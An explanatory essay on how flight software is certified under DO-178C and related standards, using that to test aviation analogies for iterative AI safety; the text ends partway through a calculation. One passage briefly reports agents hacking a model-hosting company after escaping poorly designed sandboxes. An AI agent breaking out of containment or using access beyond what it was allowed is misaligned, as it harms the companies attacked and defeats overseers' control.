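# Flight software assurance and what it implies for iterative AI safety

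## Who says aviation's safety record supports iterative AI safety, and on what grounds?

Flight software is onboard aircraft software that performs or supports functions such as flight control, navigation and engine control. Regulators approve it before the aircraft carries passengers. They ask for evidence from development assurance, which is planned work to find and remove errors in requirements, design and code before the software enters service, and to document that work so outsiders can check it.

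Iterative AI safety is the view that people can make AI safe by building systems, observing how they fail and fixing the faults they find. Its supporters often cite aviation, which was once very dangerous and is now very safe, although the people who made it so did not begin with a complete theory of air safety. The aviation professor James Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, counts about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, and puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. That figure predates the collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, but the long improvement is not in doubt. Its cause is less clear, because an airliner's wings, engines and software may have become safe in different ways.

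### Aircraft, regulators and software

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs for the EU and writes many of its safety rules. A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner applies to one of these regulators for a type certificate, which is a finding that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The manufacturer and the regulator agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it has met them. Years of analysis, ground tests and flight tests follow. Each aircraft built to the approved design needs its own certificate, and later design changes, including software changes, also need approval. If a danger is discovered after the aircraft enter service, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, change or restrict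 them.

Aviation rules distinguish accidents from incidents. Roughly, an accident is an event during a flight, between boarding and leaving the aircraft, in which someone is killed or seriously injured, or the aircraft is badly damaged or goes missing. An incident is any other event that affected safe operation or could have done so. Two airliners that pass dangerously close to each other and land normally have had an incident.

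Older airliners used cables, rods and hydraulics to carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Fly-by-wire replaces much of this with electronics. Sensors turn the pilot's stick movements into an electrical signal, a computer calculates how far each surface should move, and an actuator moves it. The computer can also keep the aircraft within limits, for example by blocking a command that would raise the nose so far that the wings lose lift. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire for its main flight controls. A software error in such an aircraft can be as serious as a broken cable in an older one, and the error is present in every aircraft that runs the same code.

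Much of the work of approving software depends on requirements, which are written, checkable statements of what a system or its software must do. A requirement for a stall warning might be that the alarm must sound within half a second of the wing passing a certain angle to the oncoming air. Verification uses reviews, analyses and tests to check whether the design meets the requirements, whether the code fits the design, and whether the finished program does what it should when it runs. Developers of airliner software usually organise this work under DO-178C, a 2011 standard that regulators accept as a means of approval.

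### The claim in its proponents' terms

In July 2026 the economics blogger Nicholas Decker stated the claim unusually directly in *AI Alignment is the Default*. Decker was arguing against *AI 2040*, a set of proposals to halt AI development at a high level of capability and use the AI of that time for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) before resuming development. Decker doubts that such a period of research would achieve much, and argues that in aviation "there is no grand theory of why airplanes crash" and engineers fix particular problems. In Decker's example, if metal fatigue in an engine brings down an aircraft, regulators mandate engine inspections, and that source of crashes goes away.

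Decker then gives the example of flying saucers. Nobody works on keeping them from crashing, because they do not exist. If someone invented them, engineers would test them and fix what went wrong, as they do with aeroplanes. Decker cites early writing about AI risk as an example of people trying to get ahead of the technology. In the 2000s, contributors to the online forum LessWrong saw the basic problem, that an AI might do things its makers do not want. But they pictured a discrete program that was itself an agent, and Decker finds no sign that they anticipated machine learning. Decker concludes that useful alignment research requires working with real systems, and that it is much the same activity as making those systems more capable. The blogger Scott Alexander has since replied to the aviation argument.

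The lesson about premature theory is reasonable, but it weakens *AI 2040* less than Decker supposes. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the plan would slow development once capable systems already exist, and that researchers would then study those systems, whose training methods would later be used for stronger models. Unlike someone designing safety features for a flying saucer, these researchers would have a working system to study, and they want more time to study it before the next one is in use.

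Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was for years chief AI scientist at Meta, has repeatedly compared AI safety to jet safety. In one version, he likened worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He argued that AI would become safe through iterative refinement, as cars and aeroplanes had, and that mistakes along the way might likewise hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity. The argument depends heavily on that last premise, because iterative refinement requires people to survive each mistake and correct it.

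LeCun put more emphasis on work before release in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*. He rejected the idea that developers would switch on a superintelligent system and it would immediately escape. He compared this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and, without testing it, send it over the ocean with a thousand people on board. He said airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", most of it too technical to explain to the public. TIME's editors added a note at this point that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety.

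In the same interview, LeCun also makes a hardly iterative proposal, that designers build fixed objectives into an AI system so that, by construction, it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. In a conference conversation in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he combined this proposal with iteration, saying that a design would make AI safe in outline and engineers would then work out the details, as they had with jet engines. He conceded that nobody had yet solved the problem of choosing the objectives and guardrails. Even so, he said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as one's next jetliner was to blow up.

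The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries in the world, while AI has little regulation. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving assistance also needs careful testing and government authorisation, and that chatbots don't need this because the risk of major harm from them is small. His answer doesn't resolve Thompson's objection for general-purpose models. If designers and regulators together produced the low odds of a jetliner blowing up, those odds don't automatically apply to a product that no regulator has had to approve.

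LeCun has kept to this view through the AI incidents of 2026. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, the journalist Emily Forlini (2026) asked him about cases such as the one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun, by then at a new company called AMI Labs, called them "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. He was even more confident in Seoul on 12 October 2026. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports him saying that developing AI is safer than building a jet, provided that people set appropriate safety standards. He added that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no system with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule over people. His Seoul argument relies more on standards that developers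 must meet before release than on decades of corrections in service, which are a different source of safety.

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that promotes a culture of progress, supplies the historical premise but does not conclude that it supports iterative AI safety. *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, Crawford's essay for The Roots of Progress and LessWrong, describes how the Wright brothers avoided the fate of Otto Lilienthal, a glider pioneer who died after losing control in the air. The Wrights decided that control was the main problem and spent years on gliders before adding a motor. They sometimes flew a glider from the ground as a kite, and when they went up themselves they stayed low over soft sand. They found the published aerodynamic data unreliable, so they built a wind tunnel to collect their own. Samuel Langley, a rival with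 more money and a head start, put power ahead of control, and his last machine crashed into the Potomac River.

Crawford stresses that no theory of the time could have replaced this trial and error, and that the process did not make the Wrights safe. Orville Wright crashed during a demonstration flight, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Commercial aviation's excellent safety record came later, "incrementally, iteratively, over decades". But Crawford expressly declines to claim that this pattern transfers to AI, and leaves it to experts in each field to judge how much care a technology needs. The essay therefore supports iterative AI safety less strongly than its most famous sentence, quoted alone, would suggest.

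Others draw nearly the opposite lesson from aviation. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reported on an article by David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, who wants AI companies to copy the layers of safeguards used in aviation and nuclear power. He sees aviation as the model of an industry that puts protections in place before a disaster.

### Three things that "iteration" can mean

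Part of the reason one industry can serve both sides is that "iteration" covers three different practices.

Accident learning means making a technology safer by investigating crashes and changing designs or rules in response. The standard example is a structural failure in the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. In January and April of 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators at Farnborough in England put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate the stretching of the cabin on each flight. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Metal fatigue had caused a crack to start at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall, where stress concentrates, and grow a little with each cycle until the metal gave way. De Havilland gave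 later Comets a thicker skin and redesigned openings, and the whole industry changed how it designed and tested pressurised cabins.

The two crashes revealed an error in De Havilland's testing as well as one in the aircraft. Before the crashes, the company had put a section of cabin through many thousands of pressure cycles. But that section had earlier taken a heavy overload, which unintentionally strengthened the metal at the corners where cracks would start, so it lasted far longer than the aircraft in service did.

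Engineers can also learn from incidents and defects without waiting for a crash, and Higgins's account of US aviation is an argument for moving away from learning through accidents as soon as possible. In 1997 government, industry and labour groups formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to look for hazards in data before they caused accidents. Airlines agreed not to compete on safety and to share what they knew. Analysts now study recordings from ordinary flights and can see, for instance, that approaches to a certain runway are becoming too fast or poorly aligned. Staff can file anonymous reports without fear of punishment. Higgins thinks AI companies resemble early aviation firms, each working alone and mostly reacting to mistakes, and suggests they set up a similar body, with a button in every AI product for reporting unsafe results to it.

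Testing and fixing before release is iteration too. An engineer can run a new engine on a test stand, find a fault, change the part and run it again without putting passengers at risk. The Wrights' work with kites and a wind tunnel was this kind of iteration, and LeCun's remark about the untested transatlantic jet is also about it.

Decker appeals to all of these. The engine inspections that follow a fatigue crash are an example of learning from accidents. But Decker adds that improvement does not even need a crash: "we test proactively, we build in redundancy, and we monitor for deviations". Monitoring is learning from incidents, and proactive testing happens before release. Redundancy, or fitting spare systems in case one fails, is a precaution that designers take before they have seen the failure. So it would be unfair to answer Decker as though the essay recommended waiting for disasters.

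Defining iteration this broadly makes the claim about aviation more accurate but less useful as an argument against a pause. If iteration includes testing and fixing before release, then a rule that keeps a model out of use until it passes demanding tests is iterative, and so is a slowdown in which researchers examine existing models. Anyone who cites aviation's record to argue that AI companies should build, deploy and fix has to show that most of aviation's safety came from learning from aircraft in service, especially from accidents.

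There is a good case that learning from accidents did a great deal to make airframes and engines safer, but flight software looks different. Airlines have flown digital fly-by-wire aircraft since 1988 and now fly thousands of them. Some airliners have crashed in ways that involved their software, and people disagree about how to count those cases. But there seems to have been no early period in which faulty code caused crash after crash and investigators learned from them how to write it properly. The A320 had no service history when regulators approved it, so whatever justified their trust in its software had to exist before it carried passengers.

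## How is flight software approved before it carries passengers?

That trust rests on a series of analyses that begins with the whole aircraft and reaches the code only near the end. Engineers work out what could go wrong with the aircraft and how bad it would be. They use the answers to write requirements and decide how much checking each piece of software needs, then collect evidence that the code meets its requirements. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, never software on its own, because many dangers come from unexpected interactions between systems that looked separate.

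Ground spoilers are a small example. These panels on top of the wing rise after touchdown and destroy the wing's lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels and the brakes can grip. The requirements and numbers below are invented, and real spoiler logic is more complicated.

### From hazards to software levels

Two documents from the standards body SAE International guide the first steps. ARP4761 covers safety assessment methods. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, including how designers turn assessment results into requirements.

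Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, such as slowing down after landing. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working, worked wrongly, or activated when it shouldn't. Rushby points out that wrong or unwanted action is often worse than no action. For example, if the spoilers stay down after landing, the aircraft needs more runway, but if they rise on the final approach, the wing loses lift close to the ground and the aircraft may crash.

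Each of these outcomes is a failure condition, a state of the aircraft that results from one or more failures. Regulators use five grades:

- Catastrophic: many people could die, usually with the loss of the aircraft.
- Hazardous: a few people could die or suffer serious injuries, or the crew could become too overloaded to do their jobs reliably.
- Major: safety margins shrink significantly, or the crew's workload rises significantly.
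- Minor: the crew has slightly more to do, or passengers suffer some inconvenience.
- No effect on safety.

The more severe a failure condition is, the rarer it must be. A catastrophic one may occur no more than roughly once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the current US guidance for showing that a design meets these rules.

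Designers then divide each function among sensors, computers, hydraulics and pilots, and write requirements for each part. They usually have to repeat the process, because a safeguard can introduce new dangers. In Rushby's example, an automatic system can detect and put out a fire in the cargo hold, but engineers then have to consider what happens if that system fails and what new hazards it adds to the aircraft. According to DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B*, the current edition emphasises finding and limiting unintended behaviour. For the spoilers, the single-failure rule means one faulty sensor must not be able to raise the panels in flight, so the designers require matching signals from the left and right landing gear.

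At some point, engineers stop analysing the inside of a component for safety. Instead, they specify what it must do and require it to do exactly that. They treat software this way. Each piece of software is assigned a level based on the worst failure condition to which it could contribute, and that level determines how much evidence of correctness engineers need. For example, software that could raise the spoilers on approach is Level A.

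| Software level | Worst failure condition | DO-178B objectives | DO-178C objectives | DO-178C objectives that need independence | How much of the code tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 | 30 | MC/DC (explained below) |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
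| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

The DO-178C totals come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025), and the DO-178B totals come from Rushby. The DO-178B totals still matter because many airliners run software approved under that standard. Level E software has no objectives, but its developers have to justify the Level E classification to the regulator.

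Independence means someone other than an item's author checks it. Published counts of the objectives that need it differ slightly. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, three more at each level than in the table. Both counts rise by thirteen between Level C and Level B. Holloway and Graydon (2018) identify those thirteen in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA that reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C. The thirteen include checking that the requirements are accurate and consistent, that the source code meets them, and that the tests have covered enough of the code.

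The biggest step in the table is from Level D to Level C. Level D requires checkers to compare the finished program with its main requirements, and Level C also requires them to examine the detailed design and the source code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, and Holloway and Graydon conclude that all the differences between those two levels are meant to increase confidence in the same result. That conclusion doesn't establish whether the extra work makes failures rarer.

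### Plans, requirements and code

Under EASA's guidance *AMC 20-115D* (2017), an applicant can use DO-178C or propose another method that gives equivalent safety. An applicant who chooses DO-178C has to satisfy every objective for the software's level, but developers choose how to meet those objectives.

Developers begin by writing plans for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. For the higher levels, they also write standards for requirements, design and code, so that reviewers have specific criteria to check against. In the certification plan, the company tells the regulator how it intends to meet the objectives, so the regulator can object before the company has spent years on the wrong approach.

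Developers next turn the requirements for the system into requirements for its software. Suppose there are two system requirements for the spoilers:

- S1: If the pilot has armed the spoilers, they must rise after touchdown without further action. They must never rise in flight.
- S2: If the pilot abandons the landing and applies power to climb away, the spoilers must go down.

High-level requirements state what the software must do, without fixing how:

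- H1: Command the spoilers to rise if they are armed and either both main landing gear legs carry weight or the wheels on both sides are turning at landing speed. Otherwise command them down.
- H2: Cancel arming if the pilot pushes the thrust levers forward.

Low-level requirements contain enough detail for a programmer to write the code directly:

- L1: Read the load sensor on each main leg every 20 milliseconds. Treat the leg as loaded after five matching readings in a row. Set "loaded" to true if both legs are loaded.
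- L2: Set "turning" to true if the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 60 knots.
- L3: Combine "armed", "loaded" and "turning" as in H1.
- L4: Set "armed" to false if either thrust lever moves forward of idle.

The code for L3 needs only two lines, in which `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or":

```
command = LOWER;
if (armed && (loaded || turning)) command = RAISE;
```

A designer added the requirement for five matching readings, which neither system requirement mentions, so that a burst of electrical noise would not count as a landing. This is a derived requirement, meaning that it arose during software design and does not trace directly to a system requirement. Developers have to send derived requirements back to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment, because a sensible detail can have effects elsewhere. Requiring five readings delays the spoilers by about a tenth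 of a second, and someone has to decide whether the aircraft can still stop in time.

Checking requirements at this stage can reveal serious mistakes before anyone has written code. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes a case study in developing collision avoidance software for drones to Level B objectives, though the team did not complete the integration phase. They translated their high-level requirements into the language of Alloy, a program that searches for situations that break a given rule. Alloy found one in which the software would recognise another aircraft as a threat but order no manoeuvre to avoid it. One requirement was vague about when a manoeuvre should start, and another did not specify which threat took priority if there were several.

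Zrelli and colleagues rewrote both requirements and added two derived ones. When they ran the search again, Alloy found no such situation. That is good evidence but not proof, because Alloy checks only situations up to a chosen size, here five objects of each kind. A reviewer who had not drafted the requirements then worked through a checklist and found further problems, including a requirement that nobody could have verified as written. The team corrected those too.

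### Trace links and what their absence reveals

Traceability means recorded links from each requirement to the code and tests that answer to it, and back again. A much simplified record for the spoilers might look like this:

| System requirement | High-level requirement | Low-level requirements | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | H1 | L1, L2, L3 | `read_gear`, `read_wheels`, `command_spoilers` | T1 to T4, and others |
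| S2 | H2 | L4 | `cancel_arming` | None |
| None | None | None | `workshop_raise` | None |

The second row has requirements and code but no test. The code for abandoning a landing may work, but nobody has shown that it does. A missing minus sign in `cancel_arming` could leave the spoilers up as the pilot tries to climb. The testers have to write the test and run it.

The last row shows the opposite problem, code without a requirement. During laboratory work, a programmer added a shortcut, `workshop_raise`, that raises the spoilers when a certain input is on, and forgot to remove it. No requirement covers it, so no safety engineer has considered what would happen if a stray signal reached that input in flight. Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code without a requirement counts as a certification finding even if it works correctly. The developers can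 delete the shortcut. If mechanics need it for maintenance, they have to write a requirement for it, submit it for safety assessment and show that the function cannot run in flight.

A complete table doesn't by itself prove that the software is right, because a link records only that somebody connected two items. Reviewers still have to read the test and decide whether it checks the requirement it is linked to.

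### Testing the spoiler rule

Verification starts with reviewers, who check that each level of requirements agrees with the one above it, that the design is consistent and that the code follows the design. Testers then run individual units of code, groups of units and finally the whole program on the kind of computer the aircraft will use. They also test abnormal inputs, such as a weight signal from the left landing gear but none from the right.

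Engineers write the tests from the requirements, because a tester who worked from the code would tend to confirm whatever the programmer had done, including any mistakes. They then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised, a measurement called structural coverage.

A single test in which the spoilers rise would run every statement in the two lines of spoiler code, which satisfies Level C. Level B also requires a test in which the decision is false. But a tester could meet both requirements with two tests that leave "turning" false and "armed" true, and half the rule would remain untested.

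Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which applies at Level A, closes much of this gap. Tests must enter and leave the code by every possible route, produce both outcomes of every decision, and give every condition both of its values. They must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, while the other conditions stay the same. Four tests are enough for the spoiler decision:

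| Test | Armed | Loaded | Turning | Expected command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Yes | Yes | No | Raise |
| T2 | Yes | No | Yes | Raise |
| T3 | Yes | No | No | Lower |
| T4 | No | No | Yes | Lower |

T1 and T3 differ only in whether the legs are loaded, T2 and T3 only in whether the wheels are turning, and T2 and T4 only in arming. The command changes within each pair.

Three tests are not enough, because each of the three conditions needs its own pair of tests with opposite results. Three tests form only three pairs, and with only two possible results, at least one pair must have matching results, leaving at most two useful pairs.

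Testing every combination would take eight tests, so the saving here is small, but it grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, and MC/DC may need as few as eleven tests.

MC/DC does not catch every mistake. Suppose the programmer misplaces a bracket and writes `(armed && loaded) || turning`. The spoilers would then rise whenever the wheels turned fast enough, including on the take-off run, when the pilot has not armed them. T4 would reveal the error. But a tester could replace T4 with a test in which the spoilers are unarmed, the legs are loaded and the wheels are still. The new set of four tests would also satisfy MC/DC, and the faulty code would pass all of them. The strength of the tests therefore still depends on the people who choose them, even when two teams both satisfy MC/DC.

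Rushby sees three purposes in MC/DC. The most obvious is thorough testing, and another is to force developers to write detailed requirements. The tests must come from the requirements but reach every branch of the code, so the requirements need nearly the same branches. If H1 had only required the software to raise the spoilers after landing, nobody could have derived T1 to T4 from it.

The remaining purpose is to find code that the requirements give no way to reach. Even if reviewers overlooked `workshop_raise` in the trace table, it would show up as code that no test had run. Such code is a concern because supposedly unreachable code has sometimes run in circumstances its developers did not foresee. Rushby warns that replacing MC/DC with a newer technique might test the code just as thoroughly but lose the other two benefits.

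### Keeping control of versions and checking the developers

All this evidence applies to only one version of the program. Configuration management tracks every version of the requirements, code, tests and tools, so that developers can rebuild the approved program exactly and airlines load only authorised versions. Developers also formally record every problem and how they resolved it.

If a company changes approved software, EASA expects it to work out what the change affects and which checks to repeat. Reducing the spoilers' matching readings from five to three would change one character of code, but the engineers would also have to change L1, reconsider its effect on safety and repeat the relevant tests.

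In quality assurance, staff who are independent of the developers audit whether the developers followed their plans and standards, record any departures and make sure they are resolved.

Regulators or their representatives also start checking before the program is finished, usually through four Stage of Involvement reviews. The first covers the plans, the second covers requirements, design and code while development is under way, the third covers the tests and their coverage, and the fourth covers the complete record. In the spoiler example, a reviewer might pick S2, follow its links downwards and find that they stop before reaching a test. Finally, the company submits an accomplishment summary, which explains how the work met the certification plan.

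In the United States, much of this checking falls to Designated Engineering Representatives, engineers whom the FAA approves but companies employ or hire. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest. The argument for this arrangement is that these engineers may know the system much better than a visiting official would, and that the FAA can draw on far more of them than it could employ itself. Its weakness is that it depends on engineers being willing to hold up a project that their employer wants to finish. At large manufacturers, the FAA delegates similar authority to a unit inside the company.

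DO-178C allows developers to start writing code before they have finished all the requirements. Umer describes a company that used Scrum, a method of working in short cycles, to develop Level A flight control software. Effort per requirement was 76% lower than in a similar project that went through the stages one after another, and the density of defects was less than half as high. The Scrum teams had to spend more on verification because they repeated checks in every cycle. The comparison covers only two projects at one company, so other differences between them may account for part of the improvement. Still, the case shows that developers can iterate rapidly under DO-178C, as long as they complete the evidence before the software carries passengers.

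### Tools, models and formal methods

The programs that developers use to produce and check flight software can also be faulty. A compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the computer, can introduce an error, and a testing tool can fail to detect it. DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool, which means producing evidence that developers can rely on its output without checking it in full.

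Qualifying a compiler takes so much work that companies usually don't do it. Instead, they test the compiled program extensively so they don't have to trust the compiler. DO-178C tightened the rules for verification tools whose results developers use to justify skipping other work.

Three supplements adapt DO-178C to particular techniques, and applicants must use them alongside the main standard. One, DO-331, covers models, such as a diagram of the spoiler logic that engineers can simulate and a tool can turn into code. Another, DO-332, covers object-oriented programming, a common way of organising large programs.

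DO-333 covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove facts about software. Tests check only some inputs, but a formal proof can cover all of them. An engineer might prove that the spoiler code never commands the panels to rise while "armed" is false.

To count such a proof towards approval, developers have to show that the mathematical model covers everything the real software could do that matters to the proof. The method of analysis must also be sound, which means it may raise false alarms but must not miss any error of the kind it is meant to rule out. Even then, the proof would not show that a landing gear sensor is giving correct readings, or that the engineers chose the right property to prove.

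### Protection outside the program

Airliner designers also assume that a computer or its software may fail in service, and arrange the system to limit the damage. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists three such arrangements in DO-178C: partitioning, dissimilar versions of software, and safety monitoring.

The most familiar protection is redundancy. Identical spare computers protect well against a burnt-out chip but poorly against a software error, because the same code makes the same mistake in the same situation. Designers can reduce that risk by using computers with different processors and separately written programs. The A320 has two kinds of flight control computer for this reason. Separate teams may still make the same mistake, especially if they work from the same faulty requirement.

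Partitioning isolates functions that share a computer. On older aircraft, the autopilot and the flight management system each had their own computers, so a fault in one could corrupt the data it sent to the other but could not stop the other from running. On newer aircraft, many functions share processors and networks, so the operating system has to keep each function within its allotted memory and processing time, even when some of the hardware fails.

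A monitor is a separate device that checks for dangerous behaviour. A monitor for the spoilers could be a small computer that reads the aircraft's height from a radio altimeter and cuts their hydraulic power whenever the aircraft is more than ten feet above the runway. If the main software wrongly commanded the spoilers to rise on approach, they would stay down. As Rushby puts it, the monitor turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which is usually less dangerous. A monitor can also be far simpler than the software it checks, which makes it easier to verify.

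This monitor enforces S1's ban on raising the spoilers in flight and does not rely on H1, so it could give protection even if H1 were wrong. But it also adds a new way to fail. If the altimeter reads too high after touchdown, the monitor will keep the spoilers down when the pilot needs them up.

### Correct code for a bad requirement

Suppose the aircraft lands in heavy rain with a strong crosswind. One side touches down first. The wing is still producing lift, so the other leg carries too little weight to trigger its sensor. The wheels slide over the water and turn too slowly to reach 60 knots. The pilot has armed the spoilers, but "loaded" and "turning" are both false, so the panels stay down when the aircraft badly needs to brake.

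The software has done what H1 requires. T3 even tests this situation. With the spoilers armed, the legs not loaded and the wheels not turning, the correct command is to keep the panels down. Once the developers have repaired the two faulty rows of the trace table, every link is in place, every test passes and MC/DC is complete. The monitor doesn't help either, since it can only stop the spoilers from rising.

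DO-178C is not a method for catching this kind of mistake. Holloway and Graydon find that its underlying argument goes from correct software to safe software, which works only if the requirements already contain everything that safety depends on. Engineers are supposed to supply those requirements through a separate safety process, under ARP4754B and ARP4761. If that process produces bad requirements, a company that follows DO-178C may just implement them correctly.

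The software level depends on the same process. If safety engineers underestimated the danger and assigned the spoiler software to Level D, its developers would have 26 objectives to meet instead of 71, and nobody would have to measure how much of the code the tests covered.

H1 has no obvious safe correction. If the software required only one loaded leg, the spoilers would rise sooner on the wet runway, but a single faulty sensor could raise them in the air. A lower wheel-speed threshold might help on some wet landings, but not if the wheels did not turn at all. To choose between these options, engineers need to know how aircraft land in bad weather and how sensors fail, neither of which they can learn from the code.

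## Why could neither testing nor crashes supply the evidence?

The work done to get software approved produces evidence that the program meets its requirements. The rule for catastrophic failures, however, limits their rate to about one in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nobody can run the software long enough to check that rate by counting failures.

### Where one in a billion comes from

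The regulations require only that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable". Official guidance explains that this means a failure so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby gives two ways to convert this into a number.

Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Suppose also that each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. For the fleet to finish its life without a catastrophe, the 100 conditions together must occur less than about once in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Divided equally, that limits each condition to about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

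The other starts from the accident record of airliners built before software became important. They had about one serious accident per million hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of those, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Dividing that by the same 100 conditions gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each, so a designer who meets the target keeps new aircraft about as safe as the old ones.

Both calculations use round numbers, and the figure of 100 conditions is mostly a convention. Modern fleets are also much larger. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, passes 10 million hours in eight months. Regulators have kept 10⁻⁹ anyway, as an aid to engineering judgement.

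### Testing for a billion hours

Even a failure-free test lasting a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, would be weak evidence that software meets a target of one failure per billion hours, because software that fails at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of passing. To be 95% confident that the software meets the target, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that software failing at the target rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. At a failure rate λ, the chance of running for T hours without failure is e^(−λT), which falls to 0.05 when λT is about 3. The test therefore has to last about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. If one failure occurs, the test has to last about 4.7 billion hours.

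*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined several ways to shorten the test. Its target was slightly stricter, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. With ten copies of the system running at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114,000 years to appear. With 10,000 copies it would take about 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten.

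Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system spends most of its time waiting for input. If a system receives one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to process it, testers can skip the waiting and finish in about 16 months. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers have little waiting to skip. They also have to check whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.

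Computing has become far cheaper since 1993, and a large data centre could probably simulate a billion flight hours. But this would show only that the software works in the simulated world. Engineers who forgot about wet runways and crosswinds when they wrote the spoiler requirement could easily leave them out of the simulator too. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, calls this the problem of relevance, meaning that testers cannot be sure a test resembles real flying in every way that matters. If the software fails in an overlooked condition that occurs once in ten million hours, that is enough to miss a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

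Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy does not solve the problem, because nobody can show that separately written programs fail independently. Suppose three such programs vote on each output, and each is wrong once in a million runs. Testers could check the individual programs in a reasonable time. If the errors were independent, two programs would be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, which the researchers ran on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts.

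Butler and Finelli also describe how a long test could mislead. If versions each failed once in 100,000 hours but failed together once in ten million, testers could run them for a century, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly would take as long as the test that redundancy was supposed to replace.

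Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an assessor who starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, the assessor should put the chance of running another t hours without one at T/(T + t), which is one half when t equals T. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify only even odds of another thousand, and the same is true of a billion.

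The exact odds depend on the assessor's starting assumption. Someone with good reasons to expect a very low failure rate would be more confident, but those reasons would have to come from somewhere other than the test.

### Learning from crashes

Airlines fly far more hours than any laboratory can test, so a supporter of learning from accidents might suggest releasing fairly reliable software and using crashes to find the remaining faults.

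This works for metal fatigue partly because cracks grow before the metal fails, inspectors can look for them on other aircraft, and heavily used aircraft tend to fail first. Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day, in new and old aircraft alike, and each has no effect until the right combination of inputs triggers it. One advantage of software over metal is that engineers who find a fault can remove it from every copy.

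The conditions that trigger a software fault can be extremely rare. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM analysed faults that customers had reported in nine widely used products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Only about 2% would appear as often as once in five years. A 5,000-year fault hardly matters in an office computer. But 5,000 years is about 44 million hours, so a fault that rare would still exceed the 10⁻⁹ per hour limit more than twentyfold if it could destroy an aircraft.

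A rough calculation gives an idea of how many crashes it would take to repair software to the required standard. The assumptions are these:

- 5,000 airliners run the same program and together fly 15 million hours a year.
- The program starts with a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and every such failure is a crash.
- Investigators always find the fault responsible. Engineers remove it from the whole fleet immediately and never introduce a new one.
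- Nobody finds faults in any other way.

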